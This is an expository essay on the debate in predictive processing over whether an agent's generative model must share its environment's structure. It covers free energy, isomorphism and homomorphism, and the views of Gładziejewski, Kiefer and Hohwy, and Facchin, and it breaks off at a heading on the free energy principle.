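# Must an agent's internal model copy the structure of its environment to predict it? The representation debate in predictive processing

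## Predictive processing and the ways a model can match its environment

Predictive processing is a framework in cognitive science and neuroscience according to which the brain predicts its sensory input from a model of how that input arises, and revises its estimates when the predictions are wrong. Researchers apply it to perception, action and learning, but they disagree about what the model must have in common with the world. Some hold that the model predicts well because it copies the world's structure. Others think a sketchy or partly false model is enough if the organism acts well or the predicted signals match the ones that arrive.

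The core idea of predictive processing dates back at least to 1867, when the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that people perceive only the effects of objects on their nerves and know the objects themselves only through unconscious inference. According to *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, the modern theory of predictive coding began as an account of certain response patterns in the visual cortex and the retina, and grew into a framework that now also covers movement, learning and psychiatric disorders.

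### Guessing causes from effects

Sensory signals underdetermine their causes. A dark patch in the visual field may come from a shadow, a stain or a hole, and the patch alone does not show which. Inferring an effect from its cause is easier. Someone who knows that there is a stain and how eyes work can predict roughly what the eye will register.

Wiese and Metzinger's primer *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* uses an example to show how predicting effects from causes, which is easy, can help with inferring causes from effects, which is hard. A teacher finds a rude note on his desk in blue fountain-pen ink. Three students own such pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher picks a suspect, has the student write out the same message, and compares the inks. If they match, he has found the culprit; if they differ, he tries the next student. The note represents the sensory signal, and its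 writer is the hidden cause. The copied message is a prediction, and any difference between the inks is the prediction error. Wiese and Metzinger point out that the brain's task is harder than the teacher's because it faces a possibly infinite range of causes, which keep changing. It therefore cannot test them one by one, and it needs errors that also indicate how to improve the guess.

In the standard picture, this happens at many levels at once. As Facchin describes it in *Are generative models structural representations?*, each level of the hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below and sends the prediction down. The lower level compares the prediction with its own activity and sends the difference back up, and the higher level changes its prediction to reduce the difference. At the bottom, the comparison is with sensory input. This repeats until error across the hierarchy is as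 low as it will go, and the state of the hierarchy at that point is its best estimate of what is causing the input. The brain also weights each error by its estimated precision, or reliability, so a visual mismatch counts for less in fog than in daylight.

Researchers have not settled whether the cortex passes errors this way. The essay *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors* uses the scheme as a heuristic and stays neutral between classical error coding and several alternatives. Wiese and Metzinger class predictive processing as a computational theory that various neural mechanisms could implement.

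The brain can remove an error by revising its guess or by acting. The philosopher Andy Clark gives an example in *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*. He predicts that he is seeing his cat, and an error ensues. He can switch to another prediction (that he is seeing the computer screen), or he can turn his head and eyes until the cat, who is sitting next to him on the desk, comes into view. The theory treats bodily movement in general the same way. The brain predicts the sensations that a movement would produce, and the body cancels the resulting error by moving. Researchers call this active inference, and many now use the term to cover both perception and action.

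Newcomers tend to object that an organism trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* lists this as the first objection people raise. One reply is that in active inference, as Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, an agent's model can assign high probability to the sensations the agent prefers, a kind of optimism bias. An animal whose model makes food and warmth probable will find a long stay in the dark room very surprising. But a model with preferences built into it departs by design from an accurate description of the world.

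Active inference is usually presented together with the free energy principle, a more ambitious claim associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the principle, anything that persists over time while staying statistically distinct from its surroundings, even a bacterium, behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) separates the two and derives a form of active inference without appeal to the principle.

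### Two systems with one interface

Asking whether a model resembles a world requires a precise description of both. Researchers who work in discrete time usually give both the same mathematical form, a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. As *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) defines it, a POMDP has five parts:

- a set of states, S, which the agent cannot observe directly;
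- a set of actions, A;
- a transition rule, T, which gives the probability of each next state for every combination of present state and action;
- a set of observations, O;
- an observation rule, M, which gives the probability of each observation in every state.

Textbook POMDPs also contain rewards. Active inference leaves them out and expresses goals as preferred observations or states instead.

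One POMDP, the *generative process*, describes how the environment actually works. A second, the *generative model*, is the agent's probabilistic account of how its observations arise, with its own states S′, transition rule T′ and observation rule M′. The two share only A, the actions they take as input, and O, the kinds of observation they produce. S′ need not have as many members as S, or members of the same sort. Da Costa and colleagues write that the model's hidden states and the states of the external world "may or may not be isomorphic", and that some of the hidden states may not exist in the external world.

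An agent's model usually starts out wrong and improves. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) simulated agents that navigated a grid world while learning its transition rule from their own trajectories. The agents' goals were set up in different ways, and those with intermediate goals along the route performed best overall but learned less about the environment's dynamics. So even on a simple grid, an agent with a less complete model may perform better.

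Writers disagree somewhat about where the generative model is. *pymdp* (2022), which introduces a software library for building such agents, calls it the agent's "probabilistic internal model of its environment", and most writers talk this way. *A coalgebraic perspective* claims only that brain states encode probability distributions, which change in a way consistent with Bayesian updating on some model, and that an observer can therefore *interpret* the brain as implicitly having that model. On this reading, comparing model and world means comparing two mathematical objects, one of which an observer has attributed to the brain. This comparison leaves open whether anything in the neural tissue resembles the world.

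### Free energy and what it leaves open

Suppose the agent has a generative model and receives an observation o. Bayes' rule gives the ideal belief about the hidden state s, where a belief is simply a probability distribution:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o)

This is the posterior. The trouble lies in the denominator. Computing P(o) means summing over every way the observation could have come about, and for a model of any size that is intractable. The agent therefore works with a simpler distribution Q(s), the approximate posterior, and adjusts it to lower a quantity called variational free energy:

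F = E_Q [ log Q(s) − log P(o, s) ]

Here E_Q is the average over hidden states, weighted by Q. Both terms inside the brackets come from Q and the model, so the agent can evaluate F without knowing P(o). In full treatments, s covers everything unobserved: the whole sequence of states, the agent's plan of action, and the parameters of T′ and M′.

To see what lowering F achieves, write P(o, s) as P(s | o) P(o). The second factor does not depend on s, so it comes out of the average:

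F = D[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ] − log P(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from the true posterior. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The second term, −log P(o), is the *surprise*, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the model. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise, and it equals surprise only when Q is the true posterior.

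*The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) links free energy to prediction error in a simple case. The agent's model treats a sensory reading φ as g(μ) plus Gaussian noise, where μ is the agent's estimate of some quantity outside it. If the agent's belief about that quantity is sharply peaked at μ, the sensory part of the free energy is (φ − g(μ))² / 2σ plus a constant, where σ is the variance of the noise. The numerator is the squared prediction error, and dividing it by the variance is the precision weighting from the hierarchical picture.

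Da Costa and colleagues mention an agent that feels warmth and infers the temperature of a heat source. In a numerical version of this example, the agent's model treats the source as equally likely to be hot or cold, and the receptor signals warmth with probability 0.9 if the source is hot and 0.1 if it is cold. Feeling warmth then has probability 0.5 under the model, so the surprise is log 2, or about 0.69. If Q gives hot and cold equal probability, the divergence is about 0.51 and F, their sum, is about 1.20. As the probability Q gives to hot rises to 0.9, the divergence falls to zero and F falls to its minimum of about 0.69.

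Every number in that calculation came from the model or the observation. Suppose the receptor is faulty and fires with probability one half, whatever the temperature. When the agent feels warmth, it performs the same calculation and reaches the same minimum, with the same 90 per cent confidence. Its belief matches its model's posterior exactly but carries no information about the temperature. *A coalgebraic perspective* identifies this gap in the formalism. Minimising free energy brings the approximate posterior close to the posterior *of the generative model*, but leaves open how that model relates to the generative process.

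A bad model often shows up in the surprise term. If it makes the actual observations improbable, free energy stays high however well the agent tunes Q, which is why active inference adds model selection (choosing among candidate models) and structure learning (adding and removing variables). *A coalgebraic perspective* grants that a model which is wrong in some way that matters cannot bring free energy down far enough for the agent to meet its preferences. But surprise depends only on how probable the model makes the observations, so two models that give every sequence of observations the same probability incur the same surprise, no matter how different their hidden states are. For example, the faulty receptor reports warmth at random half the time. A model in which the temperature itself is drawn afresh at each reading predicts the same pattern, so no run of readings, however long, would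 expose the mistake, though a second sense might.

### Four relations between model and world

Writers in this field often say that a model "recapitulates" the structure of the world, or "synchronises" with it, without specifying which of at least four possible relations they mean.

An **isomorphism** pairs every state of the world with exactly one state of the model, with none left over on either side, and preserves all the relevant relations. For two POMDPs, paired states must give the same observations with the same probabilities, and under every action they must move to paired states with the same probabilities. The two systems then differ only in their state labels, so the model is a copy of the world in the strict sense.

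A **homomorphism** preserves the dynamics but may merge states. It is a function h from world states to model states that satisfies two conditions for every state s, action a and model state t:

M(s) = M′(h(s))

the sum of T(s, a)(r) over all world states r with h(r) = t equals T′(h(s), a)(t)

Merged states must give the same observations and have the same total probability of moving into each merged group. Researchers in other fields call this kind of map coarse-graining, state aggregation or lumping.

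A toy world shows the difference between homomorphism and isomorphism. It has four states, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which it visits in a repeating cycle. States 1 and 3 emit the letter A, and states 2 and 4 emit B, so an observer receives A, B, A, B and so on. A model that alternates between two states, one emitting A and the other B, can predict every letter after the first. Mapping 1 and 3 to the A-state, and 2 and 4 to the B-state, satisfies both conditions for a homomorphism, so the model is a homomorphic image of the world. It is not isomorphic to the world, because four states cannot be paired one-to-one with two. The model does not represent whether the cycle is in its first or second half, but no observation could reveal this anyway. If state 4 emitted C instead, the A from state 1 would be followed by B and the A from state 3 by C, so a model that merged states 1 and 3 would make errors.

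**Structural similarity** is the kind of match philosophers usually have in mind. Facchin uses Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's definition, which requires that at least some elements of one system map one-to-one onto elements of the other, that at least some relations do too, and that whenever a relation holds among elements of the first, the corresponding relation holds among their counterparts. On a map, the mark for a gulf may sit above the mark for an island because the gulf lies north of the island, though the marks need not share any property with the places they stand for. The similarity need only be partial, so a map can leave out most of the landscape. It also does not guarantee good prediction, since a street plan that is right about half the streets and wrong about the rest is still structurally similar to the town.

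Partial copying and merging both fail to be isomorphisms, but in different ways. In the two-state model, each state follows the other. No two states of the four-state world follow each other, so no one-to-one pairing of the model's states with two world states preserves the "comes next" relation. A pairing preserves it only if the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4} count as the world's elements. Whether an author finds a structural similarity can therefore depend heavily on how they divide the world into elements before looking for one.

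Two systems are **behaviourally equivalent** if, given the same actions, they produce the same observations over time, whatever their internal structure. (For probabilistic systems, this has several formal definitions, which are not interchangeable.) Like the two-state model, a cycle of six states that emit A, B, A, B, A, B predicts the four-state world perfectly. But this model is larger than the world, and neither system is a coarse-graining of the other, because after six steps the model is back in its starting state while the world is halfway through its cycle. The agent with the broken receptor is a probabilistic case. Its predictions match the readings, but there is no homomorphism from world to model, since no state of the world makes warmth 90 per cent likely.

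Isomorphism implies homomorphism, and homomorphism implies behavioural equivalence, but the converses do not hold. Structural similarity fits less neatly into this order because, although every isomorphic model is structurally similar to its environment, a structurally similar model can still predict badly. It ranks above behavioural equivalence only in that it requires some shared structure, which behavioural equivalence does not.

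### Three questions and the positions on them

Debates about predictive processing tend to conflate whether a model resembles the world with whether it must resemble the world to predict or act well. Answering the first question requires experiments on brains and trained networks, and the answer may vary from one animal or task to another. Answering the second requires proofs and counterexamples. The two-state model shows that perfect prediction does not require an isomorphism, although a brain might still contain one.

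Similarity alone is a poor guide to whether a model is a *representation*, something that stands for the world. Dolega, in *Moderate Predictive Processing*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's remark that "isomorphisms are cheap". Any map is structurally similar to a great many things, so its structure cannot settle which of them it represents. Philosophers therefore add conditions about use, for instance that the inner structure guides action and can do so when its target is absent. Facchin stresses that the similarity must hold between the world and the representational vehicle, the concrete thing in the head, and not only between the world and a theorist's equations. One can also accept all the mathematics but deny that it describes representations. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that predictive processing admits a purely formal or dynamical reading,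 but argues that under this reading it no longer explains thought about things.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if the rat's brain contains a map of its surroundings, other good navigators may not need one. A proof that good predictors share some structure with their world also does not show that the structure represents anything.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Jakob Hohwy, on what Clark calls the conservative side, hold that the generative model works because it shares the causal structure of the world, much as a map shares the layout of a territory. Some proponents of the free energy principle argue that an organism's internal states come to mirror external states through synchronisation, while others locate the model in the activity of the whole organism and its interactions with its surroundings. Clark thinks the brain's models are frugal tools for guiding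 action rather than mirrors of nature, though he still accepts internal representations. In *A coalgebraic perspective*, the model must predict observations with the same probabilities as the environment produces them, but its hidden states may differ from the environment's. The philosopher Nico Orlandi goes further than Clark about early vision, arguing that it consists of detectors and built-in biases that represent nothing. Facchin argues more narrowly that nobody has yet given an adequate argument for identifying generative models with structural representations.

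## The view that a model works because it shares the world's structure

The best-developed case for structural copying starts from a doubt about whether brains contain representations at all. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey complained that cognitive scientists apply the word "representation" to almost any inner state between a stimulus and a response. Under his *job description challenge*, anyone who posits a representation must show that it does the job of standing in for something and does not simply pass an effect along.

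A frog's bug detectors are Ramsey's best-known example of something that fails to qualify as a representation. Certain cells in the frog's visual system fire when a bug passes, and the tongue shoots out towards it. Ramsey thinks the cells are just links in a causal chain, and that calling them representations, though natural, explains nothing further. A fuel gauge also varies with its target, but a driver reads the gauge and learns from it, and nothing inside the frog uses the cells that way.

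Ramsey's test is stricter than the standard many neuroscientists use. Pohl et al. (2026) propose a scheme for their field in which a neural response may be sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, or functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. The frog's cells could have all four properties and still fail Ramsey's test.

### What a map does for its user

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, argues that generative models pass. His method is to take an object that everyone already counts as a representation, ask what it does for its users, and check whether the theory's posit does something similar enough. He chooses the cartographic map and finds four features that make it a representation:

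- It is structurally similar to the terrain.
- It guides its user's actions.
- It can guide them in a detached way, when the terrain or part of it is out of reach.
- It allows its user to detect that it is wrong.

He adopts O'Brien and Opie's definition of structural similarity, given in the previous section, as a partial one-to-one match between the elements and relations of two systems. They call it *second-order resemblance* because the two systems need to share only a pattern of relations, not properties such as size or colour.

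A map user can be partly or completely detached from the city the map represents. A driver following a satellite navigation display is only partly detached. The display shows turns she cannot yet see, but she keeps correcting her course by what she sees on the road. Someone studying a map of Tokyo in a European apartment is completely detached. Users find out that a map is bad when they get lost, not by comparing it with the city from above. They cannot work out what went wrong from getting lost alone, though, because a person with a perfect map of New York will also get lost if she thinks she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn.

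Gładziejewski requires all four conditions together because a weaker set would count some things as representations when they represent nothing. For example, a key must match the structure of its lock to work, but no one thinks it represents the lock.

He argues that generative models meet the conditions in their own way and resemble the environment in three respects, which he illustrates with tigers. First, a hidden variable in the model predicts roars and black stripes on orange with roughly the probabilities with which real tigers produce them (the observation rule M′ in the previous section's notation). Second, that variable interacts with others, such as the one for humans, much as tigers interact with humans (the transition rule T′). Third, if live tigers are more common than plush ones, the model gives them a higher prior probability. He thinks that requiring an isomorphism, or even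 a homomorphism, would be too restrictive, because a model, like a map, is selective and idealised.

The models guide action through active inference. They are at least partly detached, since the brain's own predictions control behaviour and anticipate sensory input. It is less certain whether they can work in complete detachment. Gładziejewski points to mental imagery, which activates brain areas that also serve perception, and to proposals that dreaming is the model running without sensory correction, but he calls this part of the case speculative. Error detection works as it does with maps. The brain cannot compare its model with the world directly, but it can register that its actions keep producing large prediction errors. It can then revise its current guess, as in perception, or change the model itself, as in learning. The signal is fallible because the brain may miscalculate the error.

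One objection is that such a model is still only an elaborate bug detector, since the correlation between brain states and external causes rises as prediction error falls. Gładziejewski replies that the correlation arises differently, because the world drives a detector, whereas the brain generates its predictions from within and uses input only to correct them. This reply depends on the classical scheme in which only errors travel up the hierarchy, and researchers have not established that the cortex works that way.

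### The argument from success

A similarity makes no difference to a system unless something in the system depends on it, so Gładziejewski borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's idea of an *exploitable* similarity. Facchin gives it two requirements. The system's later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relations among the representation's parts, and the corresponding objects and relations in the world must matter to the system. A street map meets both requirements when a walker turns left because two lines on the map meet, and the streets those lines represent lead where she wants to go.

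The argument that generative models have an exploitable similarity to the world starts from how organisms survive. An organism must stay within a narrow range of states, and in predictive processing it does this by acting to keep prediction error low. Its actions reliably keep error low only if it has judged its situation correctly, and it judges correctly over many occasions only if its model has the likelihoods, dynamics and priors about right. Its success therefore depends, and not by accident, on how closely the model resembles the causal and probabilistic structure of the environment. For example, someone who mistakes a live tiger for a toy may try to hug it. She might escape unharmed once, but the policy will go badly on average, and the argument concerns only long-run averages.

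This is a plausible explanation of why some organisms do well. It also answers a complaint by Michael Anderson and Anthony Chemero, who think that talk of the brain's "predictions" relies on an ambiguity. One neural signal may predict another only by correlating with it, as a barometer reading predicts rain, and this requires no model. Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, replies that describing prediction as correlation leaves out what the anticipation is for and how the brain achieves it. He thinks an inner model that resembles the source of the signals explains both.

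But Gładziejewski also reports a stronger version, which a reviewer suggested to him, and it does not hold up. Minimising prediction error selects the model that makes the observations most probable. Therefore, the argument goes, it *necessarily* makes the model's structure match the world's. But minimising error cannot separate behaviourally equivalent models. An agent whose model is the six-state cycle already predicts the four-state world perfectly, so no error will ever move it towards a copy. (A penalty for complexity might move it, but towards the two-state model, which is no copy either.)

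Jakob Hohwy and the philosopher Alex Kiefer concede in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (Kiefer and Hohwy 2017) that two very different networks of causes could in principle produce the same distribution of sensory input. They add that in real cases the chance of this is "negligible even if intelligible", but they offer no estimate, and much depends on this claim. Many senses and many possible actions surely rule out most of the rivals to a true model, but whether they rule out all that differ in structure is a mathematical question that examples from daily life cannot settle.

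### Which part of the world?

Gładziejewski limits the similarity to the part of the environment relevant to the organism's actions. He notes that an architect needs a more detailed map than a tourist does, though the architect's map is not better in any absolute sense. Williams makes this restriction central, arguing that cortical networks recapitulate the structure of the *functionally significant* environment, the part that bears on the brain's task of keeping the body within livable bounds. Two species in the same meadow may therefore have quite different models that are both good. The restriction also weakens the worry that the world is too complex for a brain to copy.

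It also suggests how to divide the four-state world. If only the letters matter to the agent, the significant elements are the groups {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and the two-state model resembles these exactly.

The view would be empty if "significant" meant whatever a successful agent's model captures, because success would then depend on similarity by definition. Williams avoids this by tying significance to homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal conditions, which a physiologist can describe without referring to the model. But this moves his position much closer to Clark's, in which models are tools for action. Dolega suggests that the two camps disagree much more about what generative models represent than about what they do, and he doubts that the framework has constraints strong enough to decide between them.

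### How a model can get the world wrong

The structural view does not easily explain why a map of Paris still represents Paris where the map is wrong. If a model represents whatever shares its structure, then a faulty model of one environment is a perfectly accurate model of some other, merely possible environment, and no model ever misrepresents anything. Kiefer and Hohwy raise this problem themselves and note that without misrepresentation there is arguably no genuine representation.

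Kiefer and Hohwy argue that a model as a whole resembles its target, but that a single part need not resemble anything and has content because of its place in the whole. For example, the hypothesis that a dog is present is about dogs because it predicts barking, depends on whether the scene is a farm or a city street, and competes with the hypothesis that a sheep is present. Its meaning cannot be fixed without fixing the meanings of the hypotheses connected to it, a view philosophers call holism about content. Kiefer and Hohwy use this view to reply to Orlandi, who points out that priors and likelihoods, taken singly, do not look like maps. They agree with her, and say that only the whole network does.

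On this account, a model by itself describes a hypothetical world, which explains how people can daydream or plan a route through a place that does not exist. Misrepresentation also requires an independent target to compare the description with. The target may be a fictional world, but in perception it is the actual environment, which the senses connect to the model. A model misrepresents its target when their structures differ in some respects but are still similar enough to give the model its content.

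To measure the divergence, Kiefer and Hohwy first consider a proposal that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski made in 1983, which compares the sensory inputs that a network would generate with those that the environment produces. They reject it as blind to the structure of hidden causes. Instead they use two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one internal and one external. In the notation of the previous section:

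internal: D[ Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ]

external: D[ P(s | o) ‖ C(s) ]

The internal divergence is the term in free energy that measures the gap between the agent's current belief Q and the posterior of its own model. If Q favors the dog being out for a walk, while the posterior favors the dog being in its pen, the agent misrepresents the world *as its model describes it*. The external divergence uses C, the distribution determined by the actual causes in the environment. The agent can reduce the internal divergence itself, but only an outside observer could calculate the external one, and even that observer would have trouble finding out C. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that the internal measure still tends to track the external one over time, because the agent learns from signals that the world supplies.

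The agent with the broken heat receptor shows where this can fail. Its belief matches its model's posterior, so the internal divergence is zero. But if the source is hot half the time, the external divergence is about 0.37, and the agent never receives an error it could learn from. Kiefer and Hohwy could fairly reply that animals usually have a second sense that would expose the fault. Their claim is about what is likely, and it depends on how richly the senses sample the world.

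The external measure, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the *same* set of possibilities, so one must already know which of the model's hidden states corresponds to which real cause. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore provisionally require a strict homomorphism between the two networks before any degree of similarity counts. Gładziejewski thought that requirement too strong. An idealised model with a few invented causes could satisfy his definition but not theirs, though the two accounts are usually cited together.

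### More similar and less similar

Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout (2022), in *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features*, distinguish two ways in which a representation can share more or less structure with its target. It can preserve more or fewer relations that the system can exploit. It can also have a finer or coarser *state space granularity*, meaning that its elements can take more or fewer distinct values. To illustrate granularity, they imagine two maps of the same five cities in identical positions, with darker dots for bigger cities. One map uses two shades and the other three. Both show the same spatial relations, but only the three-shade map shows that a certain city is large without being among the largest.

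Detail is different from accuracy. Suppose a friend who likes tea orders black tea with vanilla. A guess of "green jasmine tea" would have been detailed but wrong, while the less detailed guess "tea" would have been entirely accurate.

Kiefer and Hohwy hold that a coarse category can itself be a mistake. Suppose an animal has a single concept, dog-or-sheep. When it applies the concept to a sheep, it is not wrong. But dogs and sheep differ in size and face shape, so the real distribution of such features has two peaks, and the animal fits one broad bell curve over both. In the long run, it will predict less well than an animal with two concepts. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that there is no deep difference between this kind of ignorance and misrepresentation. This need not conflict with the case of the tea-drinker's friend, who knows the kinds of tea and merely declines to choose among them.

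Their verdict should not extend to every coarse model. Merging states 1 and 3 of the four-state world worsens prediction only if state 4 emits C, and the dog-or-sheep concept resembles the merger in that case. A model can ignore a real distinction without misrepresenting anything if the distinction never affects what the agent observes.

Rutar and colleagues conclude that behaviour goes well when the system can adjust its level of detail to the task. A parking sensor should signal small differences in distance to the car behind, but the same detail would distract a driver at motorway speed. They suggest that young children who overgeneralise their categories have temporarily settled on the wrong level. They acknowledge that neural evidence is scarce, and they leave it to others to run their proposed simulation comparing agents with adjustable and fixed levels of detail. Still, their point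 calls for a correction to the argument from success. Gładziejewski writes that the tighter the similarity, the smaller the average error of the actions that depend on it. It would be safer to say that success depends on getting the relevant structure right at a useful level of detail, and that more similarity beyond that may not help.

### Is structure too cheap?

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that we learn almost nothing from a claim about structure alone, because any collection with enough members can be given any structure. If we number four pebbles on a beach and define a relation that holds from pebble 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 back to 1, the pebbles are isomorphic to the four-state world under its "comes next" relation, even though nobody has touched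 them. As Rutar and colleagues observe, the same method could make structural similarity between brain and world trivial.

The standard reply is Shea's requirement that the similarity be exploitable. The relation on the pebbles exists only by definition and has no effect on anything. A relation among neurons counts only if later processing responds to it, which rules out nearly all the relations a mathematician could define. The requirement also explains why representation runs in one direction although similarity runs in both. The map and the city resemble each other, but the walker uses only the map as a guide. Exploitable similarity therefore depends on the user. Someone who cannot read contour lines learns nothing about hills from them.

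This deals with the pebbles but does less on the environment's side of the mapping, where the theorist still has to say which objects and relations are the counterparts. Requiring them to matter to the system narrows the choice, perhaps enough in simple cases such as a rat in a maze. It is much less clear which elements to list for a model of "the causal structure of the world", and an experimenter who could draw up the list after seeing the neural data could find a match in almost any brain.

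### Whose structure is it?

To be exploitable, the similarity must also belong to something physical in the head, because later processing responds to physical things. Facchin argues that Gładziejewski has not shown that it does. On Facchin's reading, Gładziejewski establishes the similarity by treating the generative model as a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows stand for dependencies among them. Such a graph does resemble its target, but it is a mathematical object with no causal effects, so a brain could not exploit the resemblance.

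Neuroscientists have published diagrams that map the graphs of predictive processing onto cortical circuits, but Facchin argues that these don't show that the circuits resemble the world. They would if the graphs themselves resembled the world, but the graphs show how messages pass between brain regions during inference, not things in the world such as tigers or street corners. He allows that a graph of a specific worldly target, mapped onto neural tissue, would show the resemblance, but he knows of none in this literature.

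Facchin thinks the evidence is against artificial neural networks sharing the world's structure, although they seem more promising because they are graph-like physical systems and some of them learn generative models. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths, or weights, of its connections, and each weight helps it handle many different things. A network that learns to recognise cats and then cars uses the same weights for both. No weight stands for a single element of the world, so the one-to-one mapping in O'Brien and Opie's definition does not hold.

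One could try to leave the weights out, since the definition requires only that *some* elements correspond, and a network's patterns of activity often form an orderly space in which similar things lie close together. Facchin rejects this for two reasons. First, that space describes all the patterns the network could produce, so it is as abstract as the graph; the network contains only one pattern at any moment. Second, training makes a network more accurate by changing its weights, so if accuracy consists in structural similarity, the weights ought to be part of the similar structure. He also rejects relaxing the one-to-one requirement. If one element of a representation stood for both b and c, then a representation with the content "a is next to it" would be true if a were next to either, so its content would be indeterminate.

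The argument about weights is less decisive than it looks, because weights may matter to accuracy by producing the right activity without corresponding to anything in the world themselves. The settings of a printing press likewise affect the accuracy of a map without appearing on it. Kiefer and Hohwy hold roughly this view. As Facchin reads them, the elements are patterns of neural activity, and the relations are the causal links between those patterns. For example, a pattern that stands for rain tends to trigger one that stands for wet streets, just as rain makes streets wet.

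Facchin considers this a real improvement but raises three objections. First, if the whole causal network is the representation, it is always in causal contact with the world and so cannot be detachable. Second, if the causal links between patterns are part of the representation, they can hardly also be inferences, since an inference is distinct from the representations it operates on. Third, if a pattern gets its content from its role in the network, it would have that content whether or not the network resembled anything, so resemblance isn't needed to explain the content. The first objection holds only if detachment means having no causal contact at all. Gładziejewski's navigation example already allows partial detachment, and Rutar and colleagues treat detachment as a continuum, with the retina near one end and the default mode network, a set of brain regions active in daydreaming and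 planning, near the other. The second objection concerns what to call the links between patterns and doesn't challenge the resemblance itself. The third is harder to answer. Kiefer and Hohwy say that resemblance explains why behaviour based on the model succeeds, which may well be true, but explaining success doesn't determine what the model is about. *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* shows how much remains to be explained by separating the mathematical contents of the posited states from their cognitive contents. Even if a neural population encodes the mean of a probability distribution, one would still have to explain what makes that mean the estimated distance to a tree.

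The hardest case Facchin raises for the argument from success is an ordinary computer. It can run a generative model by manipulating arbitrary symbols, which philosophers usually contrast with structural representations, and its predictions would be as good as those of any other system running the same model. A defender might reply that the computer's changes of state, grouped in the right way, still follow the model's dynamics and through them the world's. But then every implementation of a good model counts as a structural representation, and the thesis no longer explains how brains in particular predict. A related confusion is common in the literature on predictive processing, where authors write both that the brain *is* a model and that it *encodes* one. These claims differ, since Facchin's hard drive encodes several drafts of his paper without being a draft.

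He takes these arguments to show that identifying generative models with structural representations is not yet justified, but leaves open that it may be true. Facchin's *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* makes a stronger claim. It argues that no component of a simple robotic "brain" capable of active inference is the vehicle of a representation, by conditions that representationalists themselves accept. This conclusion may not extend to mammals, since a simple robot may lack components that they have.

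In a later paper, *Maps, Simulations, Spaces and Dynamics*, Facchin traces much of the dispute to the term "structural representation", which philosophers have applied to the four different things in his title. Claims about these things need different evidence. Cells in a rat's hippocampus whose relations match the layout of a maze would support a claim about maps. An orderly space of activity patterns in a trained network would support a claim about spaces, but leave open whether the network contains anything that works like a map.

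## Two readings of the free energy principle: inner states that mirror the world, and a model enacted by the whole organism

Gładziejewski and Facchin disagree about what brains contain. The free energy principle gives a more general argument that inner states mirror the world, because it starts from what anything needs to persist. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) asks what things must do *if* they exist, whereas biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist. The answer, according to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), is that a system that holds a steady state against disturbances must have internal states that "in some sense model" the external ones and perform Bayesian inference about them.

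*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* compares the free energy principle with the principle of least action in physics, which we can use to calculate a ball's path but not to learn how to throw a ball. As pure mathematics, neither principle can be refuted by experiment. Experiments can only show whether a particular organism satisfies the assumptions, so it matters a great deal what those assumptions are and what "in some sense" means.

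### Matching averages across a boundary

The principle divides the world into external states, internal states and the *blanket* states between them. In a bacterium, for example, the membrane and the filaments of the cell's skeleton stand between the interior and the surrounding medium. Some blanket states are sensory and others are active, meaning that the system affects its surroundings through them. The blanket is a *Markov blanket* if internal states i and external states e are statistically independent given the blanket state b:

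p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) p(i | b)

Someone who knew the exact state of the membrane would learn nothing more about the medium by looking inside the cell.

This might seem to rule out mirroring altogether. But Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, show that the *averages* on the two sides can still match. Their construction has four steps:

1. Take one blanket state b, and consider all the occasions on which the blanket is in that state.
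2. Average the external state over those occasions.
3. Average the internal state over the same occasions.
4. Pair the two averages, and repeat for every other blanket state.

The *synchronisation map* is the function that takes the average internal state for a given blanket state to the average external state for that same blanket state. To illustrate Markov blankets, the paper uses a minimal world with one external, one blanket and one internal quantity, each fluctuating around zero. When the blanket quantity is 2, the external and internal quantities both average −1. When it is −4, both average 2. In this world, the map returns the number it receives. In an animal, it might convert a pattern of firing rates into the position of an object.

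The fourth step can fail. If two blanket states have the same internal average but different external averages, no function can map that internal average to both external ones. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle. For example, many different retinal impressions may produce the same signal in the visual cortex, and the map still exists as long as they come, on average, from the same scene. The map exists with probability 1 if the interior has at least as many dimensions as the blanket and the statistical coupling between them is random, but it is not guaranteed if the interior has fewer dimensions.

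The construction also assumes that the organism and its environment together are at a steady state, meaning their long-run statistics do not change, and that these statistics are Gaussian. According to the paper, the method extends approximately to other distributions. The steady state is a strong idealisation for an animal that grows up or moves to a new habitat.

One can treat each internal state as encoding a belief about the outside, centred on the value the map assigns to it. When the internal state is at its average for the current blanket state, the belief equals the true posterior and free energy is at its minimum. In simulations that started from an improbable blanket state, the predictions became accurate after about 100 time steps, though one simulated system drifted from nearly exact inference into inaccuracy before it settled. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*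 (2024) still presents the map in the same form and describes the average internal state as following the most likely cause of the system's sensations.

### A weak kind of mirror

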